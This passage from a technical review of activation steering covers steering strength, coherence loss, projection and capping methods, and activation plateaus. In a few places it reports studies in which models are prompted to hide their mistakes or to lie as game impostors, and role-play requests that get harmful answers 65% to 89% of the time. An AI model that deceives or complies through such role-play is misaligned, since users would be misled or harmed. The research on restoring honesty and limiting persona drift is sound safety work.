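The simplified model has no such layer, so its probability concentrates entirely on the tokens with the highest M. A real transformer instead approaches a fixed distribution in which several tokens can keep substantial probability. As it approaches that distribution, its cross-entropy on ordinary text levels off. A flat damage curve at high strength therefore means that the prompt no longer affects the output, not that the model has become robust to steering.

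### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy, and added them at every position of the prompt.

To check the rise-and-fall pattern, they picked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200 and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. Most had a single peak and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. The pattern persisted when they steered only the last token, and when they built the vector from just ten texts of each kind. When they rescaled the vectors to length 1, they had to look at strengths as high as 2,000. These tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics.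 Choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 mostly leaves out words unrelated to the concept, so these plots are a poor test of whether such words peak earlier.

M also predicted poorly which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens generally had the most extreme log-odds when the researchers steered the final layer, but not when they steered intermediate layers. The simplified model has nothing between the steered activation and the logits, so it should work best at the final layer. At earlier layers, the theory correctly predicts the shape of the curves but cannot reliably predict which token the model will end up repeating.

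For concept probability, they had Gemma 3 12B judge the 384 completions sampled at each strength. The curves were mostly sigmoid, with several kinds of exception:

- Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Lying gave less regular curves than joy.
- At some strengths, the most probable token was a punctuation mark such as a full stop or a dash, and the output degenerated without expressing the concept.
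- In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil.

Most of the false early rise disappeared when the judge was given examples of related words that should not count, so some departures from the sigmoid came from the measurement rather than the steered model. Under the judge's instructions, a single related word was also enough, even in a meaningless sentence, so some text that scored high at large strengths may be useless.

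Cross-entropy on web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at large strengths. The levelling off supports the argument about normalisation. The U-shape is weaker evidence for the formula, because almost any smooth curve with its lowest point at zero looks quadratic nearby. A stricter test would check whether the measured curvature matches the variance of M. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* had fitted the growth of log-perplexity with an α² term, but both the theory and the tests indicate that this fit holds only at small strengths.

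Based on these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing α in two stages. The first is to find the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to choose, below that value, the α at which the output expresses the concept most often while the rise in cross-entropy stays within a set limit. This still requires a search, but over a bounded range.

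### Does steering always harm performance?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering always hurts global performance". In their simplified model, this is true almost by definition. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training distribution, so no change to its probabilities can lower it. The same argument applies to steering with a random vector or to any edit of the weights, but not to an imperfect model or to text from another distribution.

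In those cases, the terms proportional to α no longer cancel. The slope of the cross-entropy at α = 0 becomes

average M under the model − average M in the text

If the text contains more of the target concept than the model predicts, the slope is negative and a small step lowers the cross-entropy. Suppose the true frequencies of "ecstatic", "happy" and "tired" are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, while the model still predicts 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The average M is −0.10 in the text and −0.35 under the model, so the slope is −0.25. The best strength is about α = 0.22, which lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.03. Much larger strengths raise it above its unsteered value, as before.

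Benchmark results fit this more limited claim. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes rotating activations within a plane and reports tests at every 10 degrees of the circle. Accuracy on general benchmarks mostly held up, and it often exceeded the unsteered model's. Some of the variation came from formatting, because the strict scoring sometimes rejected correct answers to mathematics problems for how they were written. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons better. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, by contrast, found that MMLU scores fell as steering toward evil grew stronger. In general, large steps do harm, while the effect of a small step depends on the task and has to be measured.

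### Validity that decays away from the manifold

The explanation so far is that steering damages the output because the vector favours some tokens over others and eventually outweighs the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the damage to activations leaving the manifold, after which the later layers can no longer process them properly.

Preference and utility are both calculated from the probabilities of two answers to the same question, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability. This definition of utility assumes that both answers are competent and differ only in the concept. If steering changes the two probabilities from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises from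 log 3 = 1.1 to log 9 = 2.2. The combined probability falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so utility falls from about −3.2 to −4.6.

Xu and colleagues then introduce a validity factor D, which is close to 1 for activations near the manifold and falls as they move away:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−k)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the manifold, L sets how far validity extends, and k sets how fast it falls. All three can differ between positive and negative strengths. Preference is (aα + β)·D(α) + b, so it grows almost linearly at first and bends when D(α) starts to fall. Utility is β′·D(α) + b′. It has no term that grows with α because the steering vector is assumed to be roughly perpendicular to whatever direction supports competent answers.

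They fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. They included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with small weight updates, and direct edits to the weights, because both also shift activations and gave similar curves. The fits explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. Curves fitted to training questions were less accurate on new ones, and some of the fine-tuning curves failed badly. For difference-of-means steering of Gemma, the preference curve explained 99% of the variation on power-seeking but did worse than a flat line on psychopathy.

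The guidance was still useful in practice. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. In Gemma, these vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on the ten general concepts, using a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for difference of means. The choice of vector affects how much damage accompanies a given change in behaviour. This doesn't settle why the damage occurs, because keeping both answers probable would limit unwanted reweighting as well as movement off the manifold.

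### What would tell the two accounts apart

The validity account's main weakness is that Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the manifold. They inferred it from the same curves it was meant to explain, and other mechanisms can produce those curves. For example, reweighting alone can lower measured utility, because a large α moves probability to words that appear in neither answer. If those words form an equally good third answer, measured utility falls even though the model is no less competent.

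Normalisation can even produce the same formula. Let c be the length of the part of h at right angles to v, and let α₀ now be the strength at which h + αv is shortest. Then

1/‖h + αv‖ = (1/c)·(1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−1/2), with L = c²/‖v‖²

This is the validity factor with k = ½, apart from the constant 1/c. When we steer just before the final normalisation, the difference between two logits is a linear function of h + αv, divided by the length of h + αv, which matches the preference formula. If adding v doesn't change the value of that linear function, the difference matches the utility formula. A close fit therefore isn't evidence by itself that activations have left the manifold.

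The same algebra can be tested at the final layer without fitting any parameters, because normalisation determines α₀, L and k from the lengths of h and v and the angle between them. If the measured curves match the predicted ones, the manifold is not needed to explain them. If steering earlier layers does more damage than reweighting and normalisation predict, that would be evidence that later layers mishandle unfamiliar activations. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, such mishandling would be part of R(α), whose size they bound but whose effect they do not predict.

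Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona's answer returned to 0.5 at very high steering strengths, even after many examples in the prompt. The model may have split its answers evenly between "Yes" and "No". It may instead have ignored the question and always answered "Yes", which would also average 0.5 because the persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half. Scoring the two halves separately would distinguish these cases, unless the fixed output itself happened to be evenly split. Normalisation also predicts what the fixed output should be, and anyone with the model's weights can compute that prediction, LN(v)Wᵀ, without running a prompt.

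The most direct test changes an activation's distance from the manifold while holding the strength of the concept constant. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a second network on a billion activations, then used it to pull steered activations back toward typical ones. Fluency improved at the same concept score, mainly when the added vector was longer than an average activation. They compared the methods over a range of strengths, so a smaller α cannot explain the improvement. But the correction may have removed parts of the vector that favoured irrelevant tokens, which would also help under the reweighting account. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports that a curved path along the manifold kept outputs closer to the intended distribution than a straight path did. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the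 two paths also pass through points with different direct effects on the logits. Separating the explanations would require matching the corrected and uncorrected activations on their direct effects on the logits as well, then checking whether the more typical activation still produced better text.

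## Fixed strength against a target value in generated text

Most researchers choose a steering strength with a sweep, generating text at several strengths and scoring the results. A fixed strength moves every token's activation by the same distance, even where the model already behaves as wanted. Some newer methods instead set a target value for the activation's position along the steering vector, so the step length depends on where each activation starts.

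### Trait scores peak while coherence falls

Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested steering on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, playing a pirate, imitating Marie Curie and typing double spaces. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

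For most behaviours, trait scores rose at small strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. Since every score gets worse beyond the peak, only strengths up to it are worth considering. The choice within that range depends on how much coherence one will sacrifice for a higher trait score. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept improving at higher strengths.

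The decline in trait scores seems to conflict with the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the total probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising. The scoring method probably explains the difference. Bas and Novak gave GPT-4.1 a separate rubric for each trait, and a reply that repeats one suitable word can fail a personality rubric even though every token fits the concept.

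They also compared steering with prompting the same model to adopt the behaviour. Steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 for public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a scientist. The ranking of behaviours is uncertain, because personality traits scored far above character types such as pirates in the averages (90.8 against 67.1) but had lower peaks in the sweep.

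Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies averaged about 88. The steered average covers all trials, so if some used strengths far beyond the peak, it is lower than the average at a well-chosen strength would be.

When vectors were built from more examples, strength could be raised further before quality collapsed. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector, but part of the effect may be that the same strength moved activations less, because the difference between the positive and negative activations also shrank as they added examples. Suppose a vector has a useful part of length 3 and, with 10 examples, noise of length 4 at right angles to it, for a total length of 5. With 1,000 examples, the noise shrinks to 0.4 and the total length to about 3.03. At a strength of α = 5, the noisy vector moves an activation 25 units and the cleaner one about 15, although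 both move it 15 units in the useful direction.

### Invented facts, then repetition

Summarisation is a stricter test than an open question because a summary can be checked against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5. They scored most of these properties with classifiers, and measured perplexity, repetition and similarity to reference summaries to assess quality.

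Steering changed sentiment strongly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. They averaged 0.27 when the prompt asked for an optimistic summary.

Quality fell substantially in every model at strengths beyond about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. A fluent summary of an invented event can score well on both coherence and perplexity, so a sweep that measures only those may set the upper limit on strength too high.

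The limit also depends on the property being steered. In Llama 8B, similarity to the reference summaries held steady for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Steering toward toxicity lowered quality at strengths above 1 but produced toxic text only from about 2, so no fixed strength produced toxic text without lowering quality. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded the output of smaller ones.

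Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the best trade-off because it produced the wanted effect at a lower strength. In Gemma 12B, a sentiment shift of about 0.5 took a strength of around 1.5 with steering alone but only 0.5 with the prompt added. This fits the finding of Bigelow and colleagues that prompts and steering both add to a concept's log-odds. At equal strength, however, the combination damaged the summaries more than steering alone did.

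Sweeps of steering strength in long texts also need an unsteered baseline. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B continue a Joseph Conrad novella from its own output while steering each passage toward calm or storm. A judge rated 65% of the passages degenerate under ordinary steering and 50% without steering. The rate was 58% when they generated several candidates at different layers and strengths and kept the one that a trained probe rated closest to the intended storminess. The text also matched this target more closely than under ordinary steering, which suggests that choosing the strength by its result at each step is better than fixing it in advance.

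### Comparing strengths across models and layers

The strengths in these sweeps look comparable, since Bas and Novak and Braun and colleagues both multiply a difference of means. In both, α = 1 covers the gap between the two centroids. But the size of that gap depends on the examples, the layer and the model, and so does the usual length of the activations it shifts. A more comparable measure is the relative strength:

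‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Relative strength is the step length divided by the activation's length. A step of 20 units has a relative strength of 0.5 for an activation of length 40, but only 0.05 for one of length 400. Activations usually get longer with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream, so the same step length can be relatively large early in a network and small near the end.

In *The Assistant Axis*, a study of model personas, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set their steering strengths relative to the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer. A few very long activations can pull this average far above the typical length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that in Llama and Qwen models the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the rest. Suppose one activation in a hundred has length 5,000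 and the others have length 50. The average is 99.5, so a step set to 20% of the average is about 40% of the length of almost every activation.

Activation length also varies more in some models than in others. At the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, its standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in six Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. A fixed α therefore gives fairly uniform relative strengths at that position in the Llama and Qwen models and very uneven ones in Gemma.

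Rana's experiments showed that equal relative strengths can still have very different effects at different layers. Relative strength also does not measure where the activation lies with respect to the target region, and the gap between centroids is the better unit for that. Reporting both measures for a sweep lets others repeat the step on another model.

### What one coefficient does to direction and length

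Adding a vector usually changes an activation's direction and its length together. Let u be the steering vector rescaled to length 1, r the activation's length, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. After we add αu, the length and cosine are

r′ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²) and c′ = (rc + α)/r′

Take two activations at right angles to u and add 50 units to each. One with length 50 ends with a cosine of 0.71 and is 41% longer. One with length 200 ends with a cosine of 0.24 and is only 3% longer. To reach a chosen cosine γ, we need

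α = r·(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

The required α is proportional to r. For a cosine of 0.5, the shorter activation needs about 29 units and the longer one about 115. This explains why the researchers had to search a much wider range of α for Gemma than for the other models.

The classifiers mentioned earlier recognised concepts from an activation's direction but not from its length. For the sentiment of film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier was right 92.5% of the time with the full activation, 92.4% with the direction alone and 53.4% with the length alone. The evidence is weakest for truthfulness in Gemma, where the classifier was right only 57.6% of the time even with the full activation.

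Length can still affect text quality, and the researchers tested this by setting direction and length separately. They turned every activation to the same cosine with u, then multiplied its original length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives averages over seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The perplexity ratio compares steered with unsteered perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the task change is in percentage points.

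| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 1.2 × length | Task change, original length | Task change, 1.2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and changed the task score little, but perplexity was still 83 times its original level and the model was still broken. Turning the activations less helped far more. Going from a cosine of 0.5 to 0.3 at the original length reduced the task improvement by 0.7 points and the perplexity ratio from about 8 to 1.7. The task score peaked at a cosine of 0.5 and then fell, so the rise and fall seen in sweeps of α also appears when direction is set exactly.

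The researchers suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information unrelated to the concept. A more specific explanation is that normalisation gives the next layer the same values whatever the activation's length, so adding that layer's output changes the direction of a longer activation less.

Ordinary addition lengthens an activation. If the activation starts at right angles to u, adding enough to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes it 40% longer. In the experiments, addition kept perplexity much lower than rotating to the same cosine at constant length. However, with one fixed α for all tokens, shrinking the result back to its original length made little difference. It is unclear why length matters so much more with a target cosine than with a fixed α. The reason may be that the first token's activation is unusually long, so a fixed α barely turns it, while a common target cosine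 turns it as far as any other.

### Moving only as far as a target

Setting a target cosine for every token gives the step a defined endpoint, but it also changes tokens that already express the concept. Braun and colleagues tried skipping such tokens. They projected each activation onto the line between the two centroids and did not steer it if the projection lay beyond the centroid of the positive examples. In Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to the summaries but weakened control.

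In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) developed two methods that skip some tokens and steer the activations of the rest toward a target value. They used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to tell Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their own mistakes or dismiss a distressed user, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

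To find a direction, they trained a linear classifier on the average activations of good and bad responses to 50 prompts. Let u be the classifier's direction at length 1, and ρ the activation's projection, meaning its position along u. The classifier's boundary is at m. Good responses have a mean projection μ₊ with standard deviation σ₊, and bad ones have a mean of μ₋. The three methods they compare are:

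- Fixed coefficient: h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)u, for every token.
- Target projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m, where s = μ₊ + ασ₊.
- Mirror projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u if ρ < m.

Both projection methods leave tokens at or above the boundary unchanged. Target projection moves every token below it to the same position s, while mirror projection with α = 1 reflects each one to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. The table shows where three tokens end up when μ₋ = 0, μ₊ = 10, σ₊ = 1 and m = 5.

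| Starting projection | Fixed coefficient, α = 1 | Target projection, α = 0 | Mirror projection, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 4.9 | 14.9 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 22 | 12 | 12 |

The projection methods treat the token at 4.9 differently. With target projection, the step size jumps at the boundary, from 5 units for a token just below it to zero for a token just above it. With mirror projection, the step shrinks smoothly to zero as a token approaches the boundary.

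The strengths that Herbster and colleagues selected were much larger. For honesty in Llama, they used α = 4 for the fixed coefficient, 36 for target projection and 4 for mirror projection. In the example, these settings would move the token at 1 to 41, 46 and 33, respectively. A target 36 standard deviations beyond the mean of good responses is well outside the target region, unlike the endpoint of a step bounded by a fitted distribution. The standard deviation is calculated from averaged responses, which vary less than single tokens, so the overshoot is smaller when measured in standard deviations of single tokens. The advantage of the projection methods here therefore comes less from short steps than from leaving many tokens unchanged.

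### Behaviour, coherence and benchmarks

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a normally prompted model. A judge scored traits and coherence from 0 to 100. For Llama, steered at every token including the prompt, the results were:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
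| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2 | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The MMLU columns give accuracy on the exam, which they ran without the bad prompts. The 82.2 is the unsteered model's score.

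All three methods restored much of the behaviour. When honesty is the target, their coherence scores differ by only a few points, but their exam scores differ more. In Llama, target projection lost 16 exam points under honesty steering because the model's activations on ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary. The method classified them as dishonest and moved each one the full distance to s. Mirror projection barely moves tokens near the boundary, which would explain why it lost only 3 points on the same model. In Qwen, target projection lost less than one point under honesty steering, so the loss depends on where a model's neutral activations fall.

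Two other benchmarks gave a similar ranking. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered model's replies, so 50% means no loss. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from toxicity with a fixed coefficient, its replies won 37% of AlpacaEval comparisons at α = 1 and 6% at α = 3, the strength they had selected for that behaviour. Target projection stayed between 44% and 51% over its whole range of strengths, and mirror projection between 49% and 53%. Toxicity and coherence scores alone would not have shown most of this difference, since the fixed coefficient reached 85 for non-toxicity and over 90 for coherence at α = 3.

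The projection methods also did better in longer conversations. With the fixed coefficient, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a compassionate reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, while it stayed stable with mirror projection. Repetition across turns was also highest with the fixed coefficient and lowest with mirror projection, with target projection in between.

Mirror projection did less damage but restored less honesty. In Qwen it reached 54 on honesty, compared with 66 for target projection and 80 for the fixed coefficient. A fairer comparison would measure damage at equal levels of honesty, since a weaker fixed coefficient would also do less damage. For both projection methods, the strengths selected for honesty were the highest in the sweep, so the best settings may be higher still.

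Where the step was applied mattered more than the choice of method. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty in Llama fell to between 38 and 42 for all three methods, probably because the unsteered activations of the bad prompt kept influencing every reply.

The same honesty direction worked on tests that Herbster and colleagues had not used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, the share of honest answers from Llama rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection, 77.1% with the fixed coefficient and 75.5% with mirror projection. They also steered the two impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target projection and 80% with mirror projection. They attribute these wins to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability.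 But Llama did measurably worse on their own exams with target projection, so some of the 95% may reflect worse play. The 80% with mirror projection is better evidence that the impostors became more honest.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues apply a gentler version of the same idea to a model's persona. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the model's default persona minus the mean over the characters. Steering slightly away from the Assistant made models more willing to claim, for example, a human name and life story. Steering further produced mystical, theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma. A longer step can therefore produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

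Models also drift along this axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept them near the Assistant end, but therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. Activation capping limits this drift. With u as the axis at length 1 and τ as a threshold, it applies

h′ = h − u·min(ρ − τ, 0)

If τ = 5, an activation with projection 2 moves 3 units, to 5, while one with projection 9 doesn't move. This cap is a lower limit, despite its name, and it never overshoots τ. It is equivalent to mirror projection with α = ½ and the boundary at τ.

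Lu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 912,000 responses, some in the default persona and others in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

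Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 harmful requests that asked the model to play a compliant character. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them succeeding. They also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

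In replayed conversations, capped models stopped encouraging a user's delusions and suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people. The replays reused user messages written in reply to the uncapped model, so they don't show how the conversations would have developed under capping.

The threshold is close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant responses. If those projections are spread evenly around their average, the cap also acts on about half of ordinary responses. The steady benchmark scores are therefore more informative than if the cap rarely acted. They suggest that moving normal activations a short way, up to a typical value, does little harm.

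The cap does not set a trust radius, so nothing limits the size of each correction or their total over eight or sixteen layers. An activation with projection −40 would move 45 units to reach a threshold of 5. The cap also leaves directions at right angles to the axis unrestricted, so the capped activation may still be unusual in other ways. Lu and colleagues note that a single straight axis probably misses part of the Assistant persona, and that they tested no frontier models or models with reasoning switched on.

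A threshold also depends on the text used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. The paper compares each language's average default activation in Qwen3-32B with the English threshold. When the average is below the threshold, the cap raises the model's ordinary activations in that language, even if its persona has not drifted.

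## Small steps, plateaus and sudden changes in output

Sweeps of steering strength usually average results over many prompts, which can hide what happens to any one activation. Other experiments move a single activation by small, measured amounts, run the remaining layers and record how far the model's final activation shifts. Often the output barely changes at first, then changes abruptly within a short distance, and then levels off.

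### Between the activations of two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, compared pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the two prompts' activations at the last word after the first layer, A and B, and interpolated from A to B using 50 values of η from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the final activation moved from its original position. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for three such pairs were nearly flat at both ends and rose steeply in between. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions ("quiet" and "a" for the house pair) jumped in a similar way.

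They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions separated by sharp boundaries, and that the output hardly changes within each region. For prompts with similar meanings, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight, and they inferred that both activations probably lay in the same region. This inference is weaker because they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows that the output changed steadily but not that it changed little.

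Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice through the activations of three prompts and coloured each point by how closely its output matched each of the three originals. In OLMo-7B before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, blocks of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed. Similarly, in tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the curves were close to straight in untrained models and became steeper with more training and with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

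### Where plateaus come from inside the network

Earlier in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Activations at the layer they rotated have a typical length of about 56, so a 40-degree rotation moves them about 38 units. When they started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. They called the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

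Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the outputs of the feed-forward layers at their average over the whole path, but freezing the attention layers made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalisation, so normalisation doesn't seem necessary for the flat response to small steps, though it can explain why output stops changing at very large strengths.

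Plateaus build up over layers, so a step near the end of the network affects the output more gradually than one near the start. Moving the intervention to an earlier layer may lead to a longer range of strengths that do almost nothing, followed by a narrower range in which the output changes.

### Rotating toward meaningful and random directions

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a model responds differently to directions that carry a meaning. They rotated each activation h toward a direction d by an angle θ:

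h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to h. Rotation doesn't change the activation's length, so any effect comes from its direction. The distance moved is 2‖h‖·sin(θ/2), which is about 17 units for an activation of length 50 and a rotation of 20 degrees. Using only d⊥ also avoids a flaw in earlier comparisons. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions that subtract the original activation change the output more than directions that don't, whatever else they contain.

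The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and 30 fixed starting points, called anchors, taken from the last-token activations of five-token web passages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated each anchor at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 40, the second-to-last, to leave as many layers as possible in between. They marked the end of the plateau at the smallest angle where the median response across the 30 anchors crossed a threshold.

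They then rotated the anchors toward mixtures of two directions. If a model responds only to the overall size of a move, a mixture should end the plateau as soon as either direction alone, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. If each direction has its own threshold, an even mixture must go further, because it makes only partial progress along each one. They summarised this with an exponent p, fitted to

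(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

where x and y are the distances moved along the two directions when the plateau ends, and x₁ and y₁ are the distances needed along each direction alone. With p = 2 the points form an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as pure directions. Larger values make the curve bulge toward a rectangle, which represents fully separate thresholds.

| Direction | How it is built | Mean p (95% interval) |
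|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference of means over matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Taken from a network that splits activations into a few directions from a long learned list | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | Optimised to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
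| Principal component | Direction of high variance among 10,000 activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | Any direction, with equal probability | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The contrastive figure comes from 318 pairs of directions for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, French and Python. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested five other models, changed the layer, the threshold, the text or the measure of response, and added vectors instead of rotating. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in each of these tests. Turning the contrastive directions gradually toward random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

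The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone. That is 6% further for p = 2.42, compared with 41% further if the thresholds were fully separate. Someone combining two steering vectors would hardly notice the 6% when choosing a step length.

### Error correction and its rivals

The argument for error correction starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active concept also produces faint signals for many others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress these faint signals and let strong ones through. It therefore suppresses most of a random move, which spreads thinly over many concepts, while a move of the same length along one concept's direction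 is concentrated enough to get through.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that such a mechanism requires p above 2. With p = 2, the response is a quadratic function of the move and can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few under superposition. In a small artificial network with known concepts, they measured p between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The exponents in language models may therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the true ones.

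A high exponent p doesn't prove that a direction is one the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts. The test also failed to single out directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. Ferreira da Silva reports that this lowered the pair's trust in both J-lens and their own test.

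They also acknowledge that plateaus may have other causes. Training may make a network robust to small disturbances in general, with broad basins that draw nearby activations together. Alternatively, later layers may bring activations that are slightly off the manifold back onto it, without treating any fixed set of directions as special.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence for basins. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. The rate of change usually peaked between two real activations, but usually had no peak between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly in three models. These results fit the basin account well, but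 a network that corrects errors concept by concept could produce the same peaks.

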